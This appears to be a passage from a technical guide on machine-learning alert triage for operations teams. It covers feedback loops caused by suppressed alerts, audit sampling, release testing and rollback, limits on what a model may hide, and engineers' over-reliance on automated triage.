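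In alert triage, a recent window can miss rare failures, a risk that these averages don't show. If a certain network failure happens twice a year, a three-month window will often contain no example of it. A team can keep a recent window of ordinary alerts and add all older actionable ones, but this makes actionable alerts look more common than they are. If a window has 300,000 alerts, of which 1,500 are actionable, adding 1,500 older actionable alerts would raise their share from 0.5% to about 1%, so the team has to correct the model's scores. It should also remove older alerts whose labels no longer apply, such as those about a machine that now has a backup.

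### How a model learns from its own mistakes

Retraining can make drift worse if the model's own decisions shape the new training data. In an invented example, one type of alert fires 200 times a month, and 20 of those alerts are actionable. The team considers missing an actionable alert as bad as 19 needless interruptions, so it hides alerts with less than a 5% chance of being actionable. At 10%, this type is above the threshold, so people see all 200 alerts.

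Drift then causes the model to hide half of these alerts at random. People see 100 alerts and act on 10. The software records the other 100 as harmless, although 10 of them needed action. The next training set therefore has 10 alerts marked actionable out of 200, or 5%.

The new model's scores for this type are now close to the threshold. Suppose the original fault still hides half the alerts, and the model hides half of the rest. People see 50 of the 200 alerts and act on 5, so the recorded rate falls to 2.5%. If the next model hides every alert scored below 5%, people see none of this type and the rate falls to zero.

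| Month | Alerts shown | Truly actionable | Recorded as actionable | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The faults have not changed since the first month. Each new model fits its training data well, and hiding these alerts would count as correct in a test on the same records.

The simplest correction is to treat hidden alerts as unlabelled and leave them out. In the second month, this gives 10 actionable alerts in 100, the correct rate of 10%. This works only because the model hid alerts at random. If it had hidden mostly actionable ones, the visible alerts would give too low a rate. The correction also fails by the fourth month, when no alerts are visible.

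An audit sample also works in those cases. In the second month, the team picks 10 of the 100 hidden alerts at random and reviews them. On average, it finds one actionable alert. Each sampled alert represents ten hidden ones, so the team counts it ten times in training. This adds 10 actionable alerts to the 10 that people saw, so the estimate is 20 in 200, or 10%.

The estimate is right on average, but a single month's sample can put it far off. The ten reviews have a 33% chance of including no actionable alert, which leaves the estimate at 5%, and a 26% chance of including at least two, which raises it to 15% or more. If the team combines three months of reviews, the chance of finding no actionable alert falls to about 4%.

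*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses the same loop in AI systems that screen their own candidate actions. The correction requires every suppressed case to have a minimum chance of review. It is still an open question how large that chance must be while both the model and the data keep changing.

Selective feedback can also make actionable alerts look too common. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a triage system for security alerts whose analysts had given feedback mostly on suspicious alerts. Correcting for this lowered the share of malicious alerts from 1.4% to 0.15% in one dataset and from 3.1% to 1.2% in another. The correction covered only the test data, so the model still trained on feedback in which attacks were too common. A model trained this way will tend to show too many alerts, which people notice more readily than missing ones.

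The loop can also make a good model look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated software that advises doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, only the hard-to-predict tests still produce results. In the simulation, the AUC measured on those tests was up to 20% below the true AUC. A hospital might then withdraw a model that works well.

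They solved this by withholding the advice at random, for example in 5% of the cases where the software would have given it, and counting each of those cases 20 times. In the simulations this recovered the true AUC. Because the software makes the random choice, the team knows the exact probability. The team wouldn't know how likely a doctor was to ignore the advice, because that can depend on things nobody recorded. An operations team can do the same by showing operators a random sample of the alerts the model would otherwise hide.

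### Testing a new version before release

An update can raise a model's average performance while losing many of the alerts that the old version found. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) tested this in *STRAL* with a model that screens security alerts. On their largest dataset, with 16,077 important alerts, updating the model raised recall from 36.11% to 40.29%. The updated model found 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but it missed roughly 2,300 of the roughly 5,800 that the original had found. False alarms rose by 151%.

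One possible reason is that each update used only the latest batch of labels. In other settings the updates did less harm. On two small datasets, they cut false alarms from 14 to 11 and from 6 to 5 without losing a detection.

The researchers also tested an automatic check called Guard, which accepts an update only if recall doesn't fall and false alarms don't rise on a set of older labelled alerts. On the largest dataset, Guard kept the original model's decisions, which prevented the losses but left recall at 36%. It also used 3,550 labels instead of 2,000. Passing a check on old alerts can't guarantee that a new version will do better on future ones. On another dataset, updates that passed reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but lost two detections.

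A team that updates a triage model should therefore follow several steps:

1. Replay past major incidents and check that the new version would have notified the right team in time.
2. Find every known actionable alert that the old version showed and the new one hides, and compare recall for each alert type as well as on average.
3. Run the new version in parallel on live alerts without acting on its decisions.
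4. Let it make decisions for a few less important services first.
5. Keep the old version ready to switch back on, and agree beforehand what would justify doing so.

The team has to keep the replayed incidents out of the training data. Even then, a new version that handles all 30 replayed incidents correctly could still fail on up to about 10% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

The replay should also feed the model data in the same amounts it receives in real use. In the anomaly-detector study, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested a detector called SR-CNN on the Amazon server data. Its F1 score was 0.82 when it received the whole second half of each series at once, but 0.05 when it received one day at a time. A team that tested such a detector only on long recordings would miss this drop.

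For rare alert types, recall is too uncertain to compare. If the team knows of only four actionable alerts about expired certificates, it should look at each one that changes from shown to hidden and decide whether the change makes sense.

The parallel run must last long enough to include some actionable alerts. In the invented service with 500 of them a month, one week includes about 115. If the old version has a recall of 95% and the new one 80%, the new version would miss about 17 more that week. The team can find most of them by reading the alerts that only the old version would show. The team should extend the run if the week doesn't include a known busy period, such as month-end invoicing.

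Switching back works only if the team has saved everything the old version needs, including its threshold, its prompt and the code that prepares its inputs. After switching, the team should use the old version to recheck the alerts that the faulty one hid, since some of the problems behind those alerts may still be present. It should also keep the faulty version's unreviewed decisions out of the next training set. If the infrastructure has changed, the old model may be no better than the new one, and the team should stop suppressing the affected alerts until it has a working model.

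If the team uses an LLM, it should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and save the prompt and retrieved documents with it. A change to any of these is a new release and should go through the same steps. If the provider announces that it will retire the version, the team should start the parallel run while both versions are still available. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the team can run the same few hundred stored alerts through the model every day and look for changed decisions.

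### Limits on what the model may hide

Even a well-tested version can drift, so the team should decide beforehand which alerts the model may not hide. These limits add noise. The table uses invented figures to show how much, for the service with 100,000 alerts a month, in the month when drift has cut recall to 80%. That month, the model hides 80,000 alerts, 100 of which are actionable.

| Limit | Hidden alerts that people would now see | Actionable | Extra noise |
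|---|---|---|---|
| Never hide certain critical alerts | 400 | 8 | 392 |
| Alerts about user-facing services bypass the model | 1,500 | 15 | 1,485 |
| Notify someone if an alert lasts 15 minutes | 8,000 | 40 | 7,960 |
| Every mute expires after 30 days | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Fixed rules decide when the model is unsure | 2,000 | 12 | 1,988 |
| All five, assuming no overlap | 12,000 | 77 | 11,923 |

If a miss is as bad as 500 needless interruptions, a limit is worthwhile when more than one in 501 of the alerts it releases is actionable. All five limits meet that condition here. Together they raise notifications from 20,000 to 32,000 and cut misses from 100 to 23. The total harm, counted in needless interruptions, falls from 69,600 to about 43,000.

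In a month without drift, the model misses only 25 alerts. If the limits catch the same share of those, they raise total harm from about 32,000 to 34,500. With these figures, the limits reduce average monthly harm if drift affects more than about one month in twelve.

Before adopting a limit, a team can estimate the added workload by applying the limit to last month's hidden alerts and counting the alerts that people would have seen. Estimating the benefit is harder, because the team has to review a sample of those alerts.

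The critical list should contain alerts where even one miss could do lasting damage, such as failed backups, lost data and expiring security certificates. It should identify them by what they measure, because a renamed database would drop off a list of names and lose its protection. The exemption also has to cover grouping. Otherwise, the model could show the alert but add it to an open incident, and nobody would get a new page.

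Alerts about user-facing services are based on what customers experience, such as the share of payments that fail. They can reveal a fault even if the model hid every alert about its cause, but by then customers are already affected. Barring the model from hiding these alerts is also fairly disruptive, because a short spike may page someone needlessly.

Delaying an alert is safer than deleting it because a lasting fault eventually reaches someone. The delay also lets through more noise than any other limit in the table, since many harmless alerts last longer than 15 minutes. A team can reduce the noise by waiting longer, but it will then respond more slowly to real faults. The delay doesn't help with the hypothetical database that drops out for ninety seconds every night. For such cases, the team can notify someone after, say, the fifth brief outage in a week, which adds at least one notification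 for each harmless alert that keeps coming back. Dynatrace's feature for frequent problems did the opposite, muting problems because they recurred.

An expiry date on a mute causes little noise, because when the mute ends, people get a few alerts until someone renews it or fixes the cause. The team should also leave records from the muted period out of the training data.

Fixed rules are useful when the model lacks the information to decide, but the model's score isn't enough to identify those cases. In the earlier example, the model scored the renamed database far below an ordinary doubtful alert. The software should also use the fixed rules if the service name is new, an input is missing, or an LLM gives different answers to the same alert.

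If the whole model fails, the same fallback could release every alert, about 139 an hour instead of 28. The team needs stricter rules for that situation, such as paging people only for the two highest severity levels and putting the rest in a list.

### Whether people still catch the model's mistakes

People who rely on an automated system tend to check it less, yet teams often count on engineers to correct the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people both overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of omission and the second an error of commission.

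An engineer who accepts a wrong severity level or team assignment makes an error of commission, which they could have noticed because the incident was on the screen. A suppressed alert leads to an error of omission, because even a very attentive engineer can't question an alert they can't see. Training engineers to be more sceptical therefore helps with severity and routing but does little for suppression.

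Experiments may overstate how much experienced engineers rely on such tools. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find over-reliance among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

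There is little direct evidence about alert triage. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work. At Microsoft, engineers who used the network team's Scout didn't read the advice to ignore low-confidence answers. This suggests that a written warning isn't enough, even for experts doing their own job.

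Engineers may also get less practice when AI handles routine incidents. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that these incidents teach engineers how their systems fail, so without them engineers face the hardest incidents with less experience. He predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take longer to resolve. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this problem in 1983, but gives no data from operations teams. He recommends incident simulations as a remedy, and he works for Rootly, a vendor that has helped develop them. A team can test his prediction by tracking the repair times of its hardest incidents separately.

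*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An LLM that suggests a severity level should therefore link to the measurement behind it, so that the engineer can check the suggestion in a few seconds.

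Reviewers of hidden alerts also need to see real misses from time to time. If 0.125% of hidden alerts are actionable, someone who reviews 20 a week will see one about every 40 weeks and may stop expecting any. A team can help prevent this by including in each week's sample one or two of the known actionable alerts it uses to test reviewers.

A team can also turn suppression off for one service during one shift a month. If the service has 1,000 alerts a week and the model normally hides 80% of them, the engineer on an eight-hour shift would get about 48 alerts instead of 10. The extra alerts are more work, but the engineer practises triage without the model, and the team gets labels for alerts the model would have hidden.
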